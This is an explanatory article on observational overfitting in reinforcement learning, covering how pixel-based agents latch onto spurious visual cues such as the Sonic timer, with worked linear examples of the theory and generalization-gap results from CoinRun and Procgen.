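# Observational overfitting and spurious visual cues in reinforcement learning agents

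## What a pixel-based agent sees, and when a visual cue is misleading

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents learn from images, such as the screen of a video game or the view from a robot's camera. These images usually contain far more information than the task requires, and an agent can come to rely on parts that are irrelevant to how the task works, such as a clock in the corner or the scenery behind the action. The agent may look skilled while those parts behave as they did in training, but its performance falls when they change, even though the task is the same. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named this failure in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. A spurious cue is a feature of the image that predicts good actions or reward during training but not in general.

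### State, observation and reward in a side-scrolling game

In a side-scrolling game, the player steers a character from left to right through a level of pits, platforms and enemies while the background scrolls past. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned three such games, all from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* series, into a benchmark for learning agents.

The state of the game is a complete description of it at one moment, including the character's position and speed, where each enemy is, which doors are open, and what lies beyond the edge of the screen. The agent receives only an observation, which in the Sonic benchmark is a colour image 320 pixels wide and 224 tall. According to OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the basic concepts of the field, an observation may leave out information that the state contains. For example, a single frame with the character in mid-air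 does not show whether it is rising or falling. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made motion visible by giving their agent the last four frames of an Atari 2600 game at once.

An image can also contain details that are irrelevant to what the agent should do, which makes observational overfitting possible. Two screens may show the same character in front of the same pit and still differ in thousands of pixels because the clouds have moved or the clock has advanced.

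At each step the agent picks an action, in this case a combination of controller buttons, and receives a numerical reward. The console has twelve buttons, but Nichol and colleagues consider only eight button combinations essential for Sonic. The agent acts about fifteen times per second of game time. In the Sonic benchmark, the total reward grows with the distance the character has moved to the right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points. There is also a bonus of up to 1,000 points for speed. An episode is one attempt at a level, which ends when the character finishes the level or loses a life, or after 4,500 steps, about five minutes.

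A policy is the agent's learned rule for turning observations into actions. It usually assigns a probability to each action, written π(a | o) for action a and observation o. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

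The value function gives the expected return from a particular situation if the agent keeps following its policy. In the game, value is high at the start of a clear stretch of ground and low at the edge of a pit that the agent tends to fall into under its current policy. The agent has no direct access to these values, so it has to estimate them from the screen, which it also uses to choose its buttons.

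### From pixels to button presses

A convolutional neural network does both jobs. Its early layers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these responses into a short vector, and a final layer computes the output from it. The part of the network that produces the vector is called the encoder. Mnih and colleagues used a small network that passed four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels through two convolutional layers, a layer of 256 units, and a final layer that output one number for each possible action. The network learned its filters from the same reward signal that trained its play, without labels for enemies or walls.

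Those output numbers were Q-learning estimates. Q-learning trains the network to predict, for each action, the return from taking it and then playing as well as possible. After a move, the algorithm compares the network's prediction for that action with the reward received plus the discounted best prediction for the next screen, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

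Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They make an action more probable on similar screens if it led to more return than expected, and less probable if it led to less. The most common method in work on visual overfitting is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making several optimization passes over the recorded play. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one round (more than 20 per cent, in the setting that scored best in the paper's comparison).

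An actor-critic agent learns a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of the value function, called the critic. The algorithm compares each outcome with the critic's estimate to judge whether it was better than expected. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) typically uses a single convolutional network with one output for the policy and one for the value. The two outputs share all earlier layers. PPO usually runs in actor-critic form too.

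All of these methods learn which pixels matter only from their statistical association with reward. Suppose two patches of the screen predict the return equally well, one because it shows the pit and the other because it happens to change whenever a pit is near. The update rule has no term that favours the patch showing the pit. Which patch drives the agent's behaviour depends on incidental factors, such as how easily the filters detect each one. A digit that always appears in the same corner and typeface is easy to detect.

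### Training levels, unseen levels and the generalization gap

A level is one instance of a game. In games that generate their levels automatically, a random seed fixes the layout, the appearance or both, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of generated games from OpenAI. The agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels and then plays levels from the full range of seeds, with no further learning. The Sonic levels are hand-made, so Nichol and colleagues set aside 11 of the 58 for testing. The test levels contain mostly familiar objects and textures in unfamiliar arrangements.

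The generalization gap of a policy π is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \text{average return on training levels} - \text{average return on unseen levels}$$

A large gap between training and test performance means that much of what the agent learned works only on the training levels. Nichol and colleagues trained one PPO policy on all the Sonic training levels together. After about 50 million steps, its performance on the test levels stopped improving, while its scores on the training levels kept rising.

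A policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly on training and test levels, so its generalization gap is about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it. The gap alone is also not enough to identify its cause. An agent may have memorized the layout of the training levels, or a sequence of button presses that works there, without relying on misleading visual cues. To attribute the gap to visual cues, an experimenter has to change only the game's appearance.

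For many years, researchers could not measure a gap between training and test performance on the most popular benchmarks. They trained an agent on an Atari game and reported its score on the same game, which Nichol and colleagues likened to training on the test set. If the training and test levels are identical, the gap is zero by construction, even for an agent that relies on a clock to predict the next obstacle, because the clock is equally predictive in both.

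A high score under these conditions is weak evidence that the agent has understood the screen, or even used it. Nichol and colleagues wrote a simple program that ignores the image, tries out button sequences and replays the ones that scored highest. Fixed scripts do well in games that always unfold the same way, so they had already made the games slightly unpredictable by delaying a quarter of the actions by one frame. With a million steps of practice on each test level, the program still averaged 1,904 points, compared with 1,489 for PPO learning each level from scratch. Human players averaged 7,438.

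Training and evaluating agents in identical environments remained common after the practice was criticized. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe it as still typical of the field and argue that it masks reliance on shortcuts. When they tested Atari agents on altered, mostly simplified versions of the games, scores dropped for every type of agent they tried.

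### Progress trackers, stand-ins and distractors

Irrelevant parts of the picture differ in how they relate to reward during training, and the difference decides what harm they do.

In a side-scroller, some visual features change as the character progresses, such as the clock counting up and the background sliding left. If a competent run reaches a pit twelve seconds into a training level, the rules "jump at the edge of the pit" and "jump when the clock shows 12" earn the same reward on that level. The clock also helps the critic, because elapsed time correlates with distance covered and so with the reward still available. Both effects encourage the agent to use the clock, and Song and colleagues found that Sonic agents did rely on the on-screen timer. On a new level where the pit comes after nine seconds, an agent that follows the clock rule runs into it.

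Other features stand in for an object that does matter. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues describe agents that did this. An agent in a side-scroller could similarly use an enemy to locate a pit if that type of enemy always patrolled the pit's edge. Testing on new levels will often reveal a rule based on the clock, because pits come at new times, but it will not reveal reliance on a stand-in if the opponent or enemy behaves as before. The gap between scores on training and unseen levels then stays near zero, and the dependence shows only when someone hides the stand-in or changes its behaviour.

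A distractor varies but carries no information about which action to take. Examples are a pattern of clouds that a game redraws for every frame, or an unrelated video playing behind a robot. Distractors mostly make learning harder, because the encoder has to map many different images to the same decision, which takes more experience and uses some of the network's capacity. They can also cause problems at test time. An encoder trained on only a few backgrounds may not have learned to ignore them, so an unfamiliar background can disturb its output.

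An object's category depends on the training data as much as on the object itself. Clouds are a distractor if they change at random, but they track the character's progress if they scroll with it. When there are few training levels, even arbitrary scenery becomes informative, because the agent can recognize a level by its skyline and follow a memorized route. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish their own experiments, which explicitly tie the background to progress, from earlier ones whose changing backgrounds were tied to progress loosely or not at all.

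### Useful in training and still spurious

A spurious correlation does exist in the training data, and an agent can earn reward by exploiting it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, describes spurious correlations as involving features that are predictive in training but have no causal relation to the task. The two parts of that definition require different evidence. Recorded play is enough to establish that the clock predicts pits, but whether the clock has any causal relation to them depends on what would happen if someone changed it. Setting the clock forward by five seconds, with everything else unchanged, moves neither the pit nor the right moment to jump, whereas moving the pit changes when the agent should jump.

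On the training levels, a policy that times its jumps by the clock and one that times them by the pit may earn exactly the same reward. Training reward, the learning algorithm's only standard, therefore cannot show that either is a mistake. The clock policy is worse only on the wider set of levels that the designers also want it to play. If the game only ever had one level, jumping by the clock would work perfectly well, so whether a cue counts as spurious depends on which levels the policy is meant to handle.

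Designers rarely want anything so narrow, least of all for robots. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) examines networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The possible spurious cues are the camera's viewpoint, the background and the lighting, any of which may happen to correlate with successful actions in the training data. For example, a robot that has only picked up a cup from one table under one lamp has had no chance to learn that the lamp is irrelevant.

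An agent can also rely partly on a misleading cue. If its decision to jump depends on both the pit and the clock, it may still jump on a new level, but slightly too early or too late.

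## The formal account: one task behind many appearances

Song and colleagues first trained agents on 47 levels of the Sonic benchmark until the agents scored about 5,000 points. They then drew saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and score display in the top-left corner, as well as clouds and background textures, all of which change with the character's progress.

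An agent that saw only the scoreboard, with the rest of the screen hidden, still reached 5,000 points in training, so a few digits were enough to do well on the training levels. Song and colleagues then covered only the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on the 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains were about two and three standard deviations.

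These gains are small compared with the whole gap. An agent that scores 5,000 in training and 1,250 on new levels still loses three quarters of its reward. The remaining gap may exist because the agent could use the clouds and textures, which were still visible, in place of the timer, or because the new levels also had new layouts. Song and colleagues could not separate these causes using the Sonic scores, so they built a model in which only the appearance varies.

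### The model

The model keeps one task fixed, including its states, actions, rewards and rules for how the state changes. A level, labelled θ, affects only how the state turns into an observation:

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function f produces the features that look the same on every level, such as the character and the enemies. The function g_θ produces those that change with the level, such as the scenery, and h combines the two into one observation. Both f and g_θ take the same state s as input, so the scenery can contain information about the character's position. But the relation between scenery and position is different on each level, so a rule for inferring position from scenery that works on one level fails on the next.

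Let R_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π on level θ. If training uses n levels drawn from a distribution Θ, the generalization gap becomes

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

A policy that ignores the output of g_θ earns the same return on every level, so its gap is zero. Any gap in this model must therefore come from reliance on the irrelevant features.

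The formula also assumes that π is one definite policy, but a tester can either draw actions according to the network's probabilities or always take the most probable action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and tested the same networks both ways. On unseen levels of Miner, random button presses scored 1.17. Drawing actions scored 5.93, about five times as much, while always taking the most probable action scored only 0.60. In Heist, longer training raised the score on training levels to 6.94, but the score on unseen levels stayed near the random score of 3.54. Keshari recommends reporting the rule for choosing actions and the random score with every gap.

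### A worked example with one number

The smallest version of the model needs only one number. Suppose the state is a random number s with mean 0 and variance 1, and the right action is s itself. The agent sees two inputs, s and w·s, where w depends on the level. It uses a linear policy with two weights:

$$a = k_1 s + k_2 (w s)$$

Training reduces the average of ½(a − s)² by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error.

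With a single training level where w = 1, the two inputs are identical and the action is (k₁ + k₂)s. Any weights that sum to 1 are perfect on this level. The gradient is k₁ + k₂ − 1 for both weights, so each update changes them by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), they end at (½, ½). On a test level with w = −1, the two terms cancel and the action is 0, whatever s is.

The initial weights also affect the action on the test level. Since both weights always change by the same amount, the difference between them never changes. A network that starts at (0, 0.4) ends at (0.3, 0.7), and on the test level its action is −0.4s, which has the wrong sign. Training does not remove this initial difference because it does no harm on the training level.

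A second training level with w = −1 solves the problem because the shortcut fails there. The weights must now satisfy k₁ − k₂ = 1 as well as k₁ + k₂ = 1, and the only solution is (1, 0). A second level with w = 1 would not have helped, because it would only repeat the constraint k₁ + k₂ = 1.

Now suppose the single training level has d irrelevant copies of the signal instead of one. The 1 + d inputs are identical, so gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 1/(1 + d). With nine copies, the real signal's weight is 0.1. If a test level reverses the sign of all nine copies, the agent's action is 0.1s − 0.9s = −0.8s, which is close to the opposite of the correct action, s.

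The weight on the real signal depends on the combined strength of the irrelevant inputs, not on their number. If each of the d copies were weaker by a factor of √d, the real signal would keep a weight of ½ for any d. A large but faint background can therefore receive less weight than a small, bright timer.

### Adding levels when there are many dimensions

Song and colleagues solved a one-step problem of this kind exactly, with a state of several numbers and irrelevant features in many more dimensions. In their theorem, the irrelevant features of each training level point in directions perpendicular to those of every other level. With m training levels, the solution with the smallest weights gives the real signal a weight of

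$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

and gives each level's own irrelevant features a weight of 1/(m + 1). On any training level these add up to 1, so the action is exactly right. On a new level whose irrelevant features point in yet another direction, only the first part works. The action reaches half its proper size after training on one level and about 91 per cent after training on ten.

In the one-number example, two levels were enough because the same irrelevant input had opposite meanings in them. Levels with unrelated scenery do not conflict like this, so the policy can keep a separate small shortcut for each, and its reliance on the scenery fades gradually as the number of levels grows.

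Theory from 2025 makes this condition on added variety more precise. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. They considered a dataset that pools two collections, each with its own range of relevant factors u, such as object positions, and irrelevant factors v, such as camera viewpoints. Even if u and v are independent within each collection, they become linked in the pooled data, because the viewpoint reveals which collection a recording came from. When the collections have no values in common, the strength of the link, measured as normalized mutual information from 0 to 1, is

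$$\frac{4}{4 + C}$$

Here C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of u and v within the two collections. If each collection has a single position and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is complete. If each has two equally common positions and two equally common viewpoints, C is 4 and the link falls to ½.

Adding variety makes generalization worse when the variety is tied to the task. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and the robot model MiniVLA's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. With a real robot arm, they instead added demonstrations of a third object seen from both viewpoints, and success on new pairings rose from 20 to 75 per cent. Like the level with w = −1, the added demonstrations showed that the viewpoint does not determine the action.

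### From one step to continuous control

In most tasks, an action also affects the situations that follow. The simplest standard problem with this property is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the agent minimizes a cost that grows with the squares of both. The best policy is linear, and researchers can compute the gradient of the cost exactly, which removes the noise of ordinary reinforcement learning.

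In the LQR version of their model, Song and colleagues used observations with 100 relevant dimensions and 1,000 irrelevant ones by default. The relevant and irrelevant parts both contained the full state, each with a different linear encoding. With one training level, infinitely many policies are optimal, because for any number α a policy can put weight α on the relevant part and 1 − α on the irrelevant part. Only the policy with α = 1 also works on other levels.

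In experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. The one-step theory does not predict this growth. In that theory, the irrelevant features have the same total strength however many dimensions they occupy, and the expected error does not keep growing with the number of dimensions. Song and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the full problem's more complicated cost surface, on which gradient descent tends to reach worse solutions.

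### Wider and deeper networks

Song and colleagues then replaced the single weight matrix with a product of several matrices, as in a deep network without nonlinear units. The product is still linear, so it can't represent any policy that a single matrix can't. But adding layers reduced the gap, as did widening a two-layer version, and the overall weights also became smaller. Since the set of possible policies had not changed, the improvement must have come from the path that gradient descent took through the weights. This effect is called implicit regularization because training favors some solutions without an explicit penalty.

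The pattern was less uniform in nonlinear control tasks. Song and colleagues added irrelevant inputs in the same way to simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and moving a swimming robot, then trained PPO on ten levels of each. More layers with tanh activations helped on the pole task, and wider layers with ReLU activations helped on the swimmer. Deep tanh networks trained poorly on a running robot, where residual layers worked better.

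The experiments on image networks used pictures made from each task's state, with half of each picture produced by f and half by g_θ. NatureCNN generalized worst, IMPALA did better, and a larger version, IMPALA-LARGE, did best. The three networks ranked in the same order on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

Song and colleagues found a possible reason in a memorization test. They showed the networks only the half of the image that came from g_θ, which left nothing that could transfer to a new level. With an LQR task underneath, NatureCNN could learn 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could learn two but not five, and IMPALA-LARGE could not learn two. The networks have about 600,000, 622,000 and 823,000 parameters respectively, so the larger ones memorized fewer levels, the opposite of what size alone would suggest. NatureCNN and IMPALA also differ greatly despite being almost the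 same size, so the residual structure is a likelier explanation than the number of parameters.

On CoinRun, larger image-recognition networks also did not always generalize better. With 100 training levels, residual networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers all reached the maximum training score of 10, and scored about 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on test levels. VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, scored 9 on training levels and 3 on test levels.

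In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) doubled a PPO agent's network size, batch size and amount of play, and found no stable improvement on unseen Procgen levels. The experiment does not refute the LQR result, because they changed all three at once and the levels differ in layout as well as looks. But it does suggest that the benefit is unreliable in ordinary games.

### Why a preference for small weights can preserve a shortcut

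Smaller weights went with smaller generalization gaps in the LQR experiments, but in the one-number example the preference for small weights produces the shortcut. The policies (½, ½) and (1, 0) are both perfect on the training level, but the preference selects (½, ½) because its squared weights sum to ½, while those of (1, 0) sum to 1.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this effect in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In their linear setting with ample data, ordinary regression hardly relies on a spurious feature. Adding a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights, makes the model rely on it more. They proved that, under conditions that include ample data, the λ with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where this reliance is still increasing with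 λ. Tuning λ for the best ordinary test score therefore favours some reliance on the spurious feature.

The same holds in the one-number example if nine training levels in ten have w = 1 and the tenth has w = −1. Without a penalty, the best weights are still (1, 0). A penalty with λ = 0.1, added to the average of (a − s)², moves them to about (0.81, 0.14). Stopping training early has a similar effect because gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights nine times faster than their difference. It first raises both weights and only later returns the irrelevant one to zero.

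Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when training includes no such penalty. Extra width can therefore leave the shortcut in place. The one-step theory may reconcile this with the LQR result. In that theory, error on new levels comes from weight left over from the random starting point and from weight that the smallest solution itself puts on irrelevant features. A preference for small weights could reduce the first source but cannot remove the second. Song and colleagues derived this split only for the one-step problem, so the explanation is a conjecture for longer control tasks.

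### Can theory predict the size of the gap?

Supervised learning has many formulas that bound a network's generalization gap, usually by multiplying the sizes of its layers and adjusting for the number of weights. Song and colleagues tested several on the LQR policies. The bounds that adjusted for the number of weights grew quickly with more layers, while the actual gap shrank. On CoinRun, they tried margins, the difference between the scores of the chosen action and the runner-up, scaled by the size of the network's weights. The scaling dominated the result, so larger networks that generalized better had worse margins. They concluded that neither approach explains why the larger networks did better.

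Newer bounds depend on the policy's sensitivity to appearance instead of the size of its weights. Xie and colleagues use almost the same model as Song and colleagues, with one task and many ways of rendering it. They define R as the largest change in a policy's action probabilities when the same state is rendered differently. The performance they guarantee across all renderings rises as R falls and as training covers a larger share of the renderings. The guarantee is loose because it contains powers of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. It is still useful because it identifies R as the quantity to reduce.

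Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the gap by how much the vector from the actor's encoder reveals about which level the agent is playing:

$$\text{Gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D reflects the range of possible returns, and I(Z; L) is the mutual information between the vector Z and the identity of the level. Garcin and colleagues infer that the gap is zero when Z contains no information about the level. The one-step theory shows that measuring this on the training levels is not enough to establish a zero gap. In that theory, a policy trained on several levels gives the right action on all of them, so the level cannot be identified from its output, yet the policy still performs worse on a new level. Z must also be independent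 of the level's identity when levels the agent has not seen are included.

Outside the simplified model, some information about the level is also unavoidable. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects them. Even an ideal encoder that records only "accept" or "reject" will output "reject" more often on a level with more defective parts. Its output therefore carries information about the level even though it doesn't rely on any misleading cue.

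### What the model leaves out

In most of the experiments by Song and colleagues, the relevant and irrelevant features occupy fixed, separate positions; they move only in the CoinRun experiments. When the positions are fixed, penalizing the first-layer weights applied to the irrelevant features would solve the problem, but in a real game the same pixel may show a cloud at one moment and an enemy at the next.

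The irrelevant part also contains everything the agent needs on a training level, as the Sonic scoreboard nearly did. The results therefore apply to a very informative misleading cue, and less to distractors. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) considered an agent that trains on clean images and sees new colours or backgrounds only at test time. When nothing else changes, their bound on the loss of return is proportional to the largest distance between the encoder's outputs for the same scene with and without the distractor. The derivation compares the two cases along the same sequence of states, so it leaves out the further loss when a wrong action leads the agent into an unfamiliar situation.

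Both analyses concern on-policy training, in which the agent learns from play by its current policy. Song and colleagues left open whether wider and deeper networks would also help methods such as Q-learning, which can reuse older play. Network design is also only one influence on what gradient descent learns. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves that how well an LQR policy performs from initial states not used in training depends on how much of the state space the system explores from the initial states that were used.

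## Generated game levels as a test of what agents have learned

Song and colleagues built their own tasks, so they could change a task's appearance and nothing else. Most published generalization gaps come from video games in which a program generates the levels. These games give researchers a practically unlimited supply of unseen levels, but a new level usually changes the layout, enemies and scenery all at once, so a drop in score can have several causes.

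### From a seed to a level

The seed is a whole number that sets the starting point of a pseudorandom number generator. The generator produces numbers that look random but are always the same for that seed, and the game uses them to build the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed for this purpose. The program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It also places the crates, saws and enemies, and selects the pictures for the objects and the background.

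The same seed always generates the same level, so a list of 500 seeds defines a training set of 500 levels. CoinRun has 2³² seeds, more than four billion, so a newly drawn test level is very unlikely to repeat a training level.

Generating levels from a seed gives researchers little control over what changes. Kirk and colleagues call this process a black box because the researcher chooses only the seed. Changing the seed does not keep the layout the same while changing only the background.

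### Memorizing mazes with arbitrary rewards

Some months before CoinRun, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic agents on generated mazes. The agents had to collect some objects and avoid others, for a maximum reward of 2.1 per maze. They reached that maximum in training whether they had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. On new mazes of the simplest type, the three best convolutional agents from each training set size averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively.

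The agents could also memorize rewards that followed no rule. For each object in the training mazes, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward with probability ½. The seed fixed these reversals, so each object's value stayed the same within a maze, but the same type of object could be good in one maze and bad in another. An agent could do well only by recognizing the maze. With 1,000 such mazes, convolutional agents still scored 2.0 in training. With 10,000 they scored 1.2, or 1.6 with a larger network. Their scores on new mazes were close to zero.

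Atari researchers already had safeguards against memorization, such as starting the agent from random positions and using "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Both defeat a program that replays a fixed series of button presses. But when Zhang and colleagues added them during training, agents still memorized the mazes. Adding them only at evaluation did not reveal the memorization either, because agents that failed on new mazes still scored well on the training mazes. An agent that has memorized which objects give rewards in a familiar maze can recover from an unexpected step.

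### How many levels close the gap in CoinRun

The CoinRun character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the episode. In the original version, two small squares in the top-left corner of the image show the character's velocity. These squares help the agent on every level, unlike the Sonic timer, which appears in the same corner.

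Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply where every episode used a new level. They compared the NatureCNN and IMPALA networks. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | NatureCNN, training levels | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
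| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The gap between IMPALA's scores on training levels and new levels fell from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to less than 2 with 4,000. NatureCNN needed about 16,000 training levels to get a gap that small. Its gap shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, but 10 of those points came from a lower score on the training levels rather than a higher score on new ones. With 100 training levels, IMPALA did no better than NatureCNN on new levels.

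Other games needed far more levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones. The gap fell to about one percentage point only when the training set reached 64,000 mazes.

In a harder variant of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms, adding enough training levels improved performance even on the training levels. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged a reward of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 25,600 levels they averaged 12.2 on both, and with 409,600 both averages rose to about 15. In supervised learning, by contrast, performance on the training data usually falls as the dataset grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum when skills learned on some levels carry over to others.

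### Sixteen games with one protocol

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, including a revised CoinRun. All the games use 64 by 64 pixel images and the same 15 actions. The recommended test of generalization trains agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps on the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps on the easy one.

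To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale the return R in each:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R_max is roughly the best achievable return, and R_min is the return of a policy trained with its observations blanked out. A normalized score of 0 therefore means that the agent did no better than that policy, not that it always failed. In CoinRun, R_min is 5 and the coin is worth 10, so an agent that sees nothing still reaches the coin on about half of the levels.

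Agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because agents also did badly on the training levels.

In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order, as in a traditional video game. Each episode started on the same first level and ended at the agent's first failure. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the levels came in random order at test time, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

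### Larger networks and classical regularizers

Replacing the NatureCNN network with IMPALA gave the clearest measured gain on CoinRun. The share of new levels solved was 10 percentage points higher after training on 500 levels, and 17.5 points higher after training on 4,000. On Procgen, making IMPALA's layers two or four times as wide improved generalization further, while NatureCNN almost completely failed to learn.

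Cobbe and colleagues used IMPALA to test several standard regularizers, which are changes to training that discourage overfitting, on 500 CoinRun levels. Weight decay (L2 regularization) penalizes large weights and worked best with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. It worked best at a rate of 10 per cent but reduced the gap less than weight decay did. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread in the current batch of images, also gave a significant improvement.

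Combining weight decay, batch normalization and image augmentation worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the three methods may address similar causes of overfitting. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these methods, but it combined poorly with them.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) reports that dropout also combined badly with weight decay and augmentation on CoinRun, where every version of dropout added to them ended significantly below the baseline agent. An information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the image the network's internal vector can hold, combined well with both. On its own, it sped up learning but did not prevent overfitting.

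CoinRun levels differ in both layout and appearance, so weight decay could reduce memorization of layouts while leaving some reliance on the scenery. Its benefit therefore does not necessarily conflict with Bombari and Mondelli's result that a penalty on weights can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes a regularization penalty that favours simpler functions and applies it to the policy network of PPO agents. With 500 hard levels, the penalty raised final performance in three Procgen games and sped up learning in a fourth.

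### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

Test scores have risen since 2019, but neither scale nor better algorithms have closed the gap between training and test performance when agents train on the standard number of levels. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) started from VSOP, a policy-gradient method that uses dropout to explore more effectively. They gave it the last 16 frames instead of one, used filters that span time as well as space, and doubled the number of filters. Its mean normalized score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64, and its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, rose from 0.43 to 0.70.

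PPO did not improve when Jesson and Jiang gave it eight frames and the same type of filter, and in some games it got worse. They suggest that PPO collects informative experience too slowly for a more powerful network to help, and that such a network may instead memorize repetitive data.

PPO can benefit from higher-resolution images if the network can use them. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered the Procgen games at up to 112 by 112 pixels. They also modified IMPALA to average each feature over the whole image before the final layers, which keeps the number of weights constant as the image grows. The modified network's best interquartile mean on new levels was 0.674, compared with 0.527 for the best ordinary IMPALA. Training scores were already about 0.9. For the widest modified network, raising the resolution from 48 to 112 pixels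 narrowed the gap between training and new-level scores from about 0.3 to 0.23.

Progress has been slowest in Maze and Heist, a maze game with locked doors and coloured keys. In Keshari's longest runs, PPO scored 3.00 on new Heist levels, no better than random play, which scored 3.15. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) reports better results from agents that imitate demonstrations instead of learning from reward. Some of the demonstrators were "blindfolded", meaning that part of the task information was hidden from them. On the training mazes, agents did about equally well whether they imitated ordinary or blindfolded demonstrators. With further training, scores on new mazes fell slightly for agents that imitated ordinary demonstrators and rose for those that imitated blindfolded ones.

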